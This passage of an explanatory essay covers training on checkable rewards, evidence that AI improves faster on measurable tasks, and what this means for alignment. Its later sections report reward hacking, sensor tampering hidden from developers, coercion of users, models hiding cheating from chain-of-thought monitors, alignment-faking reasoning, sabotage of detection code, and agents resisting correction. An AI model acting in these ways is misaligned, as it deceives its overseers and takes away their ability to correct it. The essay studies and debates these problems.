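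2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. In the simplest version, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
3. The learning algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The difference is the answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

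Suppose the model writes 16 answers and 4 are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. DeepSeek also divided these figures by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step that *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) leaves out.

If all 16 answers are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has only about a 15 percent chance of getting at least one of 16 answers right. The method therefore works best on problems that the model can already solve sometimes.

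An early version, R1-Zero, raised its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, from 15.6 to 71 percent. Its answers grew longer during training, and it began to recheck its own steps without having seen examples of this. But the answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, because the reward did not measure readability. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered accuracy.

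DeepSeek also wanted the finished model to be helpful and harmless. No program can check those qualities, so DeepSeek used reward models to score them. It did this only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of training, because it had found that training against these reward models for longer could lead to reward hacking. This is fairly direct evidence that a checkable reward stays useful for longer in training than a judged one.

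### Which tasks are checkable?

The AI researcher Jason Wei turned this into a general claim in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). He proposed that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily someone can verify the results. Five properties make a task easy to verify:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking one solution takes only seconds.
- A system can check many solutions at the same time.
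- The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, as well as pass or fail them.

Wei's example of a task that is hard to verify is choosing a healthy diet. Anyone can propose a diet in a sentence, but it may take years to find out whether it works.

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, made a similar argument in November 2025. He said a task suits training if a model can practise it, meaning the model can start afresh after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward for each. He expected other tasks to lag because models would have to learn them by imitation or through skills that happened to carry over.

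Checking time alone can make a large difference. Suppose training takes a million attempts. If each check takes two seconds and 1,000 computers share the work, the checking takes about 33 minutes. A doctor who spent ten minutes on each answer would need about 83 years of full-time work. An AI judge could read the answers much faster, but the weaker rubric judges described earlier gave a lot of undeserved credit.

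### Evidence from benchmarks

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, based mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

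The assessment gives Wei and Karpathy only limited support, because METR compared recent progress on well-specified tasks with earlier progress on the same kind of task. Progress on other tasks may also have doubled, or may not have changed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the result applies to more complex work. METR also guessed that AI assistance with research caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, which is a different cause from the kind of reward used in training.

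Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how fast models improved with and without writing out long reasoning before answering. On three of its four measures, the reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. Those three measures consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning. The timing fits the claim that AI systems improve faster on tasks whose results can be measured, but developers also began to let models do more computation per answer in the same few months. Epoch AI had no comparable measure of writing or advice.

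An earlier prediction based on the same idea was less accurate. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, especially on easily verified programming tasks, because companies were spending much more on reinforcement learning. By August, the length of software task that models could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with a historical average of about 210. Progress was about 50 percent faster than that average, without a very large jump.

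### Which research tasks do AI agents complete?

OpenAI's staff give its agents many kinds of research work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimated that in October the agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

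Measurability does not explain that difference well. Engineers can test inference code for correct output and time it, so it is one of the easier kinds of research work to check. Monitoring a training run takes some judgement about whether an odd reading matters. Inference code may be harder to write, or may depend on details of OpenAI's systems that the agents don't know. The success rates were also measured at only one time, so they can't show which tasks the agents improved on faster.

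METR has tried to compare the two kinds of task more directly. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

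Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed tests useful. But it also reports that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". So the models improved at a task that only people could score, though they still did it less well than they write code. The scale has too few grades to show whether they improved faster or slower at this task than at programming.

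An older METR study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, tried to approximate the difference using tasks that a program could score. According to notes by chrisg777, METR sorted the tasks by how messy they were and found similar rates of improvement on messy and tidy ones. This is some evidence against the claim, since messy tasks look more like ordinary work. But even the messy tasks had automatic scoring, which Wei and Karpathy consider the most important property.

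### Code that passes its tests

A mathematics problem and an essay are hard to compare because they differ in many ways besides how people score them. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by scoring the same piece of work twice, once with a program and once by hand.

In 2025, METR used automatic tests and manual review to assess code that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for 18 tasks from real open-source software projects. The code passed all the automatic tests on 38 percent of the tasks. A person then reviewed it as a project's maintainers would before accepting it, and METR (2025) reported that it "very rarely passed manual review". The code often lacked adequate documentation or tests of its own, or was badly organised, and the automatic tests did not check for these problems.

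The model was already old by 2026, and the study covered only 18 tasks. In METR's follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers reviewed AI-written code that had passed the tests of a popular benchmark. They would have rejected about half of it. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the rejection rate may have changed since.

Both studies show that test results overstate how much usable code a model produces, but neither shows that usable code increases more slowly in relative terms. If the share of tasks on which a model passes the tests rises from 40 to 80 percent, and maintainers always accept half of the passing code, the share of tasks with accepted code also doubles, from 20 to 40 percent. Usable code would fall behind only if maintainers rejected a growing share of the passing code, which might happen if models learned in training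 to satisfy tests at the expense of other qualities.

### Rapid progress on work that people judge

The strongest evidence against a simple version of the claim that AI systems improve faster on measurable tasks comes from freelance projects judged by people. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) collected 240 projects that clients had paid professionals to do, including architecture, video animation, game development and product design. People compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent succeeded at 2.5 percent of the projects in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded at 41.3 percent in November 2026.

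Human judges decide the score here, so a lack of automatic checks did not prevent rapid progress. But the score can rise suddenly because a project usually fails if any important part is bad. Suppose every project has ten parts that must all be right. An agent that gets each part right 69 percent of the time completes about 2.5 percent of projects, while one that gets each part right 91.5 percent of the time completes about 41 percent. A moderate improvement in reliability would be enough to produce the whole rise.

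A program can also check many of those parts, such as whether a file opens, a game runs or a video has the right length, though it can't check whether a client would like the result. Agents may have learned to use design software through tasks with automatic checks and then applied that skill to projects without them. The index therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from verifiable rewards.

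Developers can also train models directly on judged work. Motwani and colleagues did this with short stories, using Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They first had the model write several stories from one prompt and pick the best by comparing them in pairs. A stronger model rated the picked stories above unselected ones. A model can therefore recognise a better story than it usually writes.

They then trained the model to write stories that a frozen copy of itself preferred, adding new criteria one at a time so that it could not keep exploiting the same ones. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5 percent of the time. The model kept improving for more than 1,000 training steps, whereas training with a fixed rubric levelled off after a few hundred. This is only one small model, and writing better stories than the original does not make it a good writer.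 But the result shows that developers can make substantial progress on a task that has no objectively correct answer.

### Does practice in mathematics improve other work?

Huan and colleagues (2025) looked at more than 20 reasoning models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* and found that most of the gains in mathematics did not carry over to other subjects. They were testing whether practice in mathematics teaches a model to think more carefully about everything, in which case it might not need direct training on advice.

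Researchers trained two copies of one model on mathematics alone. One copy learned to imitate worked solutions, and the other was rewarded for correct answers, a method called reinforcement learning. The rewarded copy generally kept or improved its abilities on other tasks, while the one trained by imitation often lost some. Because both copies began as the same model, the difference probably comes from the training method. However, the other tasks included answering questions about a text and following instructions in ways a program can check, so good results on them are only weak evidence about how well the model writes or gives advice.

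In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) found that training on verifiable rewards carried over poorly to open-ended requests such as outlining an essay or planning meals. Models did better when they were trained to reason before answering such requests, with a reward model scoring their answers. The benchmarks mostly relied on AI judges, which may have favoured some styles of answer, but the comparison suggests that models improve more at open-ended work when they are trained on it directly.

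These experiments used small models and short training runs. The largest companies train on many kinds of task together and rarely publish what happens when they leave one out. Skills may carry over better in their models, or they may only seem to because the companies also trained on those skills.

### Rewards, effort and visibility

Progress may look faster on checkable tasks because their rewards are better for training, because developers work harder on them, or because the progress is easier to see.

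DeepSeek had to limit its training on judgements of helpfulness, which supports the first explanation. The studies of over-optimised reward models and rubrics described earlier also support it.

Developers' effort seems to matter as well. Epoch AI's fourth measure came from WeirdML, a programming test in which a model has only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A program can score the results, yet progress on the test did not speed up when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI suggests that recent training had not focused on this kind of problem. If so, checkable results are not enough to speed up progress. However, the analysis had only about a year of earlier data, so it might have missed a real acceleration.

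It is hard to tell how much of the faster improvement on measurable tasks comes from better rewards and how much from greater effort, because developers often choose to work on mathematics and code for their easily checked answers. Developers also have a commercial reason to work on other tasks. Motwani and colleagues cite an estimate that 56.4 percent of real use of language models involves open-ended requests. They also report that the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks has widened as reinforcement learning has expanded. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), describes rubrics as one response to that gap.

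Part of the apparent gap may come from the choice of benchmarks. Wei observed that nearly all the popular benchmarks of the previous decade were easy to verify, and that benchmarks that are hard to verify would struggle to become popular. Published scores will therefore mostly show progress on checkable tasks, however much AI systems improve on other tasks. METR (2026) limited its claim accordingly, calling Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier model "on verifiable tasks". It thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

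Even tests with checkable results can stop showing progress once models solve most of the problems. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's earlier set, which made it difficult to say how much better it was than its predecessors.

There is also no common scale for comparing speeds of improvement. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, so a gain of ten points may mean more on one part of a scale than on another. The choice of scale can change which of two tasks appears to have improved faster. The table compares the best scores on the Remote Labor Index with the success rates of OpenAI's research agents, and also expresses both as odds (the number of successes per failure).

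| | Remote Labor Index | OpenAI's research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Change in success rate | 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months | 23% to 46% in 7 months |
| Average gain per month | 3.0 points | 3.3 points |
| Average growth in odds per month | 29% | 16% |

OpenAI's agents improved slightly faster in percentage points, but freelance work improved much faster in odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one.

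In a better test, researchers would train copies of one model with equal budgets, some on a task whose results can be checked and others on a task whose results must be judged. Experts would score the work on both tasks at regular intervals, without knowing which copy produced it. This would hold effort constant and make progress about equally visible on the two tasks, though the experts would still need a way to compare a gain on one with a gain on the other. Matt Putz, a researcher who worked on METR's update, told MIT Technology Review that he expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

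## What does this mean for aligning advanced AI?

Aligning an AI system means getting it to pursue what people want, even when nobody is checking. If training works best on goals that are easy to measure, a more capable system may become very good at selling people things and only slightly better at helping them decide what to buy. Paul Christiano, who led the backflip experiments described earlier, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that this imbalance could eventually cause people to lose control over the future.

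### From measurable goals to lost control

Christiano's example is an election. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts how Bob will react to each one. Trial and error doesn't help with working out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society Bob wants, because no quick result shows which advice was good. Christiano gives five pairs of goals like these:

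| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them work out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Increasing what they know |
| Raising reported life satisfaction | Helping someone live a good life |
| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing real control over resources |

The goals on the left are often decent proxies for those on the right, which is why people use them. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, sets out the rest of the argument in steps:

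1. People already find it easier to pursue goals they can measure.
2. Machine learning widens the difference.
3. People therefore give AI systems measurable proxies to pursue in policing, lawmaking and business.
4. These systems gain more and more influence over decisions.
5. The proxies come apart from what people want, but by then people can't take the influence back.

Christiano expects that by the last step, companies will profit mainly by manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. He expects police forces to reduce complaints by suppressing them.

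The first step is hard to dispute, since employers had the same trouble long before computers. The evidence for the second step is mixed, because AI agents have also improved quickly at freelance work that people judge. Tobias Baumann replied to Christiano that organisations already pursue what is easy to measure, and that difficulty with other goals may be a limitation of current methods, not of advanced AI. Christiano agreed that AI doesn't have to work this way. He was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong with methods that try many things and do more of what works.

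The argument holds as long as AI improves persuasion faster than it improves human reasoning. If AI makes advertisers ten times better at persuading people, but makes people only twice as good at spotting a misleading advert, people become easier to mislead. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, expected AI to strengthen human reasoning as well and thought this might solve the problem by default, but reasoning would have to improve as fast as persuasion.

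Competition makes the third and fourth steps plausible. In Clarke's example, a police department may keep crime-prediction software despite its bias because extra staff would cost more and reported crime might rise without the software. Shah questioned the example because people might not prefer the alternative, which is higher crime, higher costs and only human bias. Clarke accepted that a system with a measurable goal can be better than the people it replaces, but worried that each such choice sets a precedent for more powerful systems later.

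### Why people might not fix the proxies

People can still change most of the proxies they use today. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days, and social media companies have added survey answers to their rankings. Christiano expects repairs like these to work for a while, but he thinks the systems will eventually become too complex for people to repair unaided. He expects people to then automate the repairs, using systems that also pursue measurable goals.

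Clarke describes five things that could stop people from correcting course:

- Competition: a company or government that gives up a useful system falls behind those that keep it.
- Lobbying: people who profit from a system resist limits on it. Clarke notes that Facebook spent $17 million on lobbying the US government in 2019.
- Ambiguity: the measured results keep improving, so people can reasonably disagree about whether anything is wrong.
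- Dependency: society can no longer function without the systems.
- Opposition: the AI systems themselves resist being changed.

He compares this with the British colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns, and trade with the British made people better off at first. Later, the British turned to manipulation, confiscation and conflict.

Clarke thinks the last two mechanisms could make the loss permanent, and Shah agreed that they matter most. Dependency alone seems too weak to make it permanent, since people can rely on a system and still improve it, as they do with electricity grids. The argument for permanent loss therefore rests mostly on opposition. The second half of Christiano's post explains how this could arise. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that seeks influence for its own purposes has a reason to score well, because people give more influence to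 systems that seem useful.

Carl Shulman, another researcher who replied to Christiano, doubted that people would stay only partly in control for long. In his view, people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo harms such as click-maximising feeds. People who had already lost the power to do this would lose nearly all control. Christiano thought it more likely than not that people would solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe.

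### A reward taken from the world for each user

A designer who distrusts human opinion as a reward could base the reward on an action's consequences instead. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that powerful agents will need to learn mostly this way. They object to "prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action before anyone has seen its result, because an agent trained on such ratings can't discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate.

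A grounded reward can still come from a person, as long as they report a consequence. Someone who eats a cake and says it was tasty gives a grounded reward, whereas a chef who approves of the recipe gives a prejudgement. Silver and Sutton list more than twenty other signals, including cost, profit, exam results, likes, income, pain and energy consumption. An agent trying to reduce global warming could use measured carbon dioxide levels.

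Silver and Sutton acknowledge that an agent pursuing just one of these signals could not serve as a general assistant. They therefore suggest letting a neural network produce the reward:

1. The user states a goal, such as "improve my fitness".
2. The network selects relevant signals, such as heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, and combines them into one number.
3. The agent learns by trial and error how to increase that number.
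4. The user says how satisfied they are, and the system adjusts the network accordingly.

For example, the network might begin by giving 1 point for every 1,000 steps and 1 point for every hour of sleep. An assistant that persuades its user to take a midnight walk of 6,000 steps and lose two hours' sleep gains 6 points and loses 2. If the user complains, the network can raise the value of an hour's sleep above 3 points, so that the walk loses more points than it gains. After that one piece of feedback, the assistant can learn from every night's data. This is what Silver and Sutton mean when they say that a little human data could support a lot of autonomous learning.

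They also see a safety benefit. If an agent were told to make paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for one another, and say it does not guarantee perfect alignment. They add that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents that stop thinking in human terms may be harder to interpret.

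Many of the listed signals would make poor rewards by themselves. Carbon dioxide levels rise and fall by several parts per million with the seasons, so an agent could hardly detect its own effect on them. Beta blockers, which are common heart medicines, lower the resting heart rate without making anyone fitter. The proposal therefore depends on the fourth step, in which people notice such problems and correct the reward.

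### Planning around the correction

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that agents that learn from experience will probably become very powerful, but he thinks the proposed reward would make them dangerous.

A sufficiently capable agent rewarded for heart rate, sleep and steps could force its user to exercise under threat of death and stop the user from switching it off. It could drug the user to increase recorded sleep, or attach the step counter to a paint shaker. An agent told to help someone learn Spanish over five years could steal money to pay for tutors, or bribe whoever runs the exam. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward would give the agent a reason to force or manipulate the user into expressing satisfaction.

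Byrnes has the same objection to the adjustable network. If it can weight a hundred signals in any combination, but every combination rewards some kind of coercion or tampering, then choosing cleverly among the combinations doesn't help. He calls this "a 100-dimensional snake pit".

Byrnes expects the usual trial and error in reward design to keep working until agents can plan well enough to treat the developers' reaction as another obstacle. The table uses invented rewards for a fitness assistant over a year to show why better planning matters.

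| Plan | Reward per day | People's reaction | Total after one day | Total after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the user exercise | 3 | They leave it running | 3 | 1,095 |
| Tamper openly | 10 | They stop it after a day | 10 | 10 |
| Tamper in secret | 5 | They don't notice | 5 | 1,825 |

An agent that looks only one day ahead tampers openly, so people find the fault and correct it. If the agent plans for the whole year, it tampers in secret, and its developers see no misbehaviour and have no reason to change the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proofs that regular correction works, described earlier, assume that the agent lets people change its reward. Byrnes argues that a capable agent would not.

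Some researchers have suggested giving agents only short-term rewards. According to the table, this would lead back to open tampering, which people can correct. But Byrnes points out that agents would then lose the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Research towards a new material, for example, may bring no reward for months.

A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that reward hacking would hold back capable agents before they became dangerous. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, had a reward it could hardly exploit. But an agent rewarded for research papers might learn to write convincing papers whose ideas don't work, and its developers would have to fix that before they could sell the agent.

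Byrnes replied that developers could get around this without solving alignment. They could give the user a reward button to press only once they were sure the work had succeeded. A user can see whether a billion dollars has arrived in the bank without understanding how the agent earned it. Such an agent could be very profitable until it became able to seize the button. The commenter thought that an agent capable of earning a billion dollars could probably seize the button already, so using one safely would require real progress on alignment or security.

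Byrnes's examples assume an agent that gets nearly all of its motives from its reward and has enough power to coerce people. He says that current language models do not get their motives this way. He thinks that a safe reward function probably exists, since some people are both highly capable and kind, but that nobody has found one. His objection does not show that Silver and Sutton's plan would fail for weaker agents, which people can still watch and correct. But weaker systems have already learned to hide misbehaviour when training penalises the signs of it.

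### Rewarding the signs of honesty

Honesty can't be measured directly. A developer can instead reward visible signs of it, such as a model admitting that it took a shortcut, or penalise signs of dishonesty, such as a plan to cheat in the model's written reasoning. In either case, the model can score better by changing those signs without becoming more honest.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Someone who counted only the open shortcuts would have thought the penalty was a success. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

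In the coding experiments described earlier, Baker and colleagues found the same problem when the penalty was deliberate, although light training with the penalty made the model more capable and better behaved. They suggest that developers may have to accept somewhat worse behaviour to keep the reasoning informative, which they call a monitorability tax.

Other companies have made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that in some of OpenAI's training runs, the language models that scored the answers could also see the reasoning behind them. It says Anthropic had made the same error. OpenAI concluded that this had not made its models' reasoning less informative, and the reviewer mostly agreed. Letting a grader see the reasoning may therefore do little harm if the reward hardly depends on that reasoning.

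Even so, such errors make models harder to assess. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that misleading reasoning might cause researchers who see bad behaviour to wrongly conclude that the model didn't intend it. If a company uses that reasoning to train a successor, the successor's reasoning could also be misleading. Anthropic did not rely much on written reasoning when it argued that its models were safe, which limits the damage in its case.

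Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not be enough. In small experiments reported in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised models only for their final answers. When a model lost reward for admitting in its answer that it had cheated, it also stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning. The tasks were deliberately simple, so the effect may be weaker in larger systems, but developers routinely penalise unwanted answers.

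### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model that games coding tests is otherwise harmless. They gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to those methods. One method was to end the program early with a signal that the testing software treated as success.

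The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to cheating, in ways the training had not rewarded. When asked about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned in half of its responses. In another test, the researchers asked it to help write software for detecting reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of attempts.

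MacDiarmid and colleagues then applied ordinary safety training based on human preferences about conversations. Afterwards, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The training improved the behaviour it sampled but left much of the rest unchanged.

Changing the instructions worked better. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. They think the model had associated cheating with being the kind of system that does other bad things, and that permission to cheat broke the association. The result suggests that what a model learns from a reward can depend on how it interprets the behaviour that earns the reward.

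The researchers made cheating easier to learn than normal, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in ordinary training. The result still gives developers a reason to fix flawed tests, even when the cheating itself does them little harm.

### Asking AI to do the research

Alignment research might progress much faster if AI systems did it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, asks in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) how people would know whether the research was good. Some work aims to improve a score, such as the share of planted faults that a monitoring system catches. Other work resembles ordinary experimental science, where researchers can repeat an experiment or test a prediction. The hardest work to evaluate is conceptual, such as an argument that a training method will remain safe in systems far more capable than today's.

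Carlsmith thinks that experimental work will be easier to automate safely and that its results could then help people automate the conceptual work. He treats deliberate sabotage as a separate danger. An AI system could produce weak research on purpose to keep researchers from succeeding, and reviewers who struggle to evaluate the work might not notice.

When good proposals are rare, most of the proposals that reviewers accept can be unsound, even if the reviewers are usually right. Suppose an AI system produces 100 conceptual proposals, of which 10 are sound. If reviewers accept 9 of the sound proposals and 30 percent of the unsound ones, which is 27, only a quarter of the accepted proposals are sound. Training the system to win acceptance may then make its unsound proposals more convincing. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, described earlier, training raised the acceptance of wrong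 answers to reading questions by 24 percentage points. If the acceptance of unsound proposals rose by the same amount, to 54 percent, only about 16 percent of the accepted proposals would be sound.

Byrnes makes the same distinction when he discusses the reward button. He expects the button to work for making money, because users can check their bank balance. He doesn't expect it to work for alignment research, because the agent would learn to produce whatever convinced them. Researchers have disagreed about alignment for years, which he takes as proof that incorrect arguments can convince intelligent people. The commenter replied that checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one, so people should be able to use AI for most of the work.

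If people can check the AI system's solutions, though, they could probably also supervise AI directly, as SoerenMind pointed out in reply to Christiano's post. Automated research would still save time, but it helps least with the problems that make alignment difficult, where people can't tell good work from bad.

The 2026 experiments described earlier support a cautious version of the plan, since AI agents completed many of OpenAI's research tasks but reportedly designed no tests of AI ability that METR's staff found useful. These experiments measured ability, so they can't show whether a more capable system would be trying to help.

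### Treating the written reward as evidence

Most reinforcement learning agents treat their reward function as a complete statement of the goal. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed that an agent should treat it as evidence about what the designer wanted. The designer wrote the reward with certain situations in mind, so it says little about situations the designer never considered. The agent compares possible goals using this rule:

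probability of a goal, given the reward ∝ prior probability of the goal × probability that the designer would write this reward if that were the goal

The second factor depends on how well the reward would have worked in the situations the designer was thinking about. In one experiment, the designer wrote a reward for crossing grass and dirt, but the agent also encountered lava, which the designer had not mentioned. An agent that took the reward literally often walked through the lava. An agent that used the rule could not tell whether lava was dangerous, so it went around it.

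The rule also applies to Byrnes's paint shaker. A designer gives 1 point per 1,000 steps while thinking only about people who walk. The agent considers whether the designer wants a high step count or wants the user to exercise. The reward would work equally well for both goals when people walk, so it doesn't favour either. If the agent thought the two goals equally likely beforehand, it still thinks so after seeing the reward.

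| Plan | Value if steps are the goal | Value if exercise is the goal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the user to walk 10,000 steps | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shake the counter for 50,000 steps | 50 | −5 | 22.5 |

Uncertainty alone doesn't stop the tampering, since shaking the counter has the higher average reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their agent plan cautiously, giving most weight to the goals under which a plan does badly. A cautious agent chooses the walk. But if an agent considers enough possible goals, almost any plan will do badly under at least one of them, so too much caution would stop it from doing anything useful.

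In assistance games, which some of the same researchers developed, an agent and the person it works for both try to achieve what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The agent keeps learning about the goal from the person. This setup can give the agent a reason to accept correction, whereas Byrnes's agents have no such reason.

For example, suppose an assistant is considering deleting some old files. It estimates a 60 percent chance that this would help, worth 10, and a 40 percent chance that it would do harm, worth −10. Deleting them without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If it asks first and the person always decides correctly, the person will allow the deletion only if it would help, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the person decides wrongly one time in ten, asking is still worth 5.

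The advantage of asking disappears as the assistant becomes more confident. At 95 percent confidence, deleting the files without asking is worth 9, while asking a person who is wrong one time in ten is worth only 8.5. Not asking is fine if the confidence is justified, but an assistant with mistaken beliefs about what people want can become just as confident, and will then ignore the person who could have corrected it. Ryan Carey made this criticism in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018).

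Both methods therefore need a good set of possible goals and sensible starting probabilities. In the step-counter example, an agent that saw only a 5 percent chance that anyone wants steps for their own sake would give shaking the counter an expected value of about −2, so it would choose the walk without any special caution. Researchers in 2017 had no practical way to give an agent this kind of common sense about human goals.

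### Models that already understand what people mean

Language models have now learned much of that common sense from text. A model asked to improve someone's fitness can recognize without a formula that shaking a step counter doesn't help. This is probably the main reason to expect alignment to be easier than people used to argue.

Much of a model's good behaviour may come from learning to predict text and then imitating example answers. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* found that most of the safety-related behaviour it studied in Gemini came from these stages, not from later ones such as reinforcement learning. The researchers did not claim that this holds for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini.

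Some experts have become much more optimistic. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher also considers most current language models "pretty well aligned", but disagrees that the work is nearly finished.

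Byrnes accepts that friendly behaviour in current language models is some evidence that they are friendly, because the models inherit this behaviour from the people whose writing they imitate. He expects the evidence to become less relevant as more of a model's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning. In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that reward hacking will return as a serious problem because rewards "are written in code, not in natural language".

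That is only partly true now, because a rubric can refer to honesty or kindness directly. But the models trained on rubrics learned to satisfy the judge while the quality of their answers fell. Stating the goal in words makes the reward easier to write, but the hard part is then judging whether an answer meets the goal.

Understanding a goal also doesn't mean a model will pursue it. The models that Baker and colleagues trained wrote out plans to get around the tests, so they evidently knew what the tests were for. Models that ran vending businesses lied to suppliers, though they could presumably have explained why lying is wrong. Developers can use a model's understanding to write better rewards and catch more mistakes, but training on those rewards may still change whether the model acts on what it understands.
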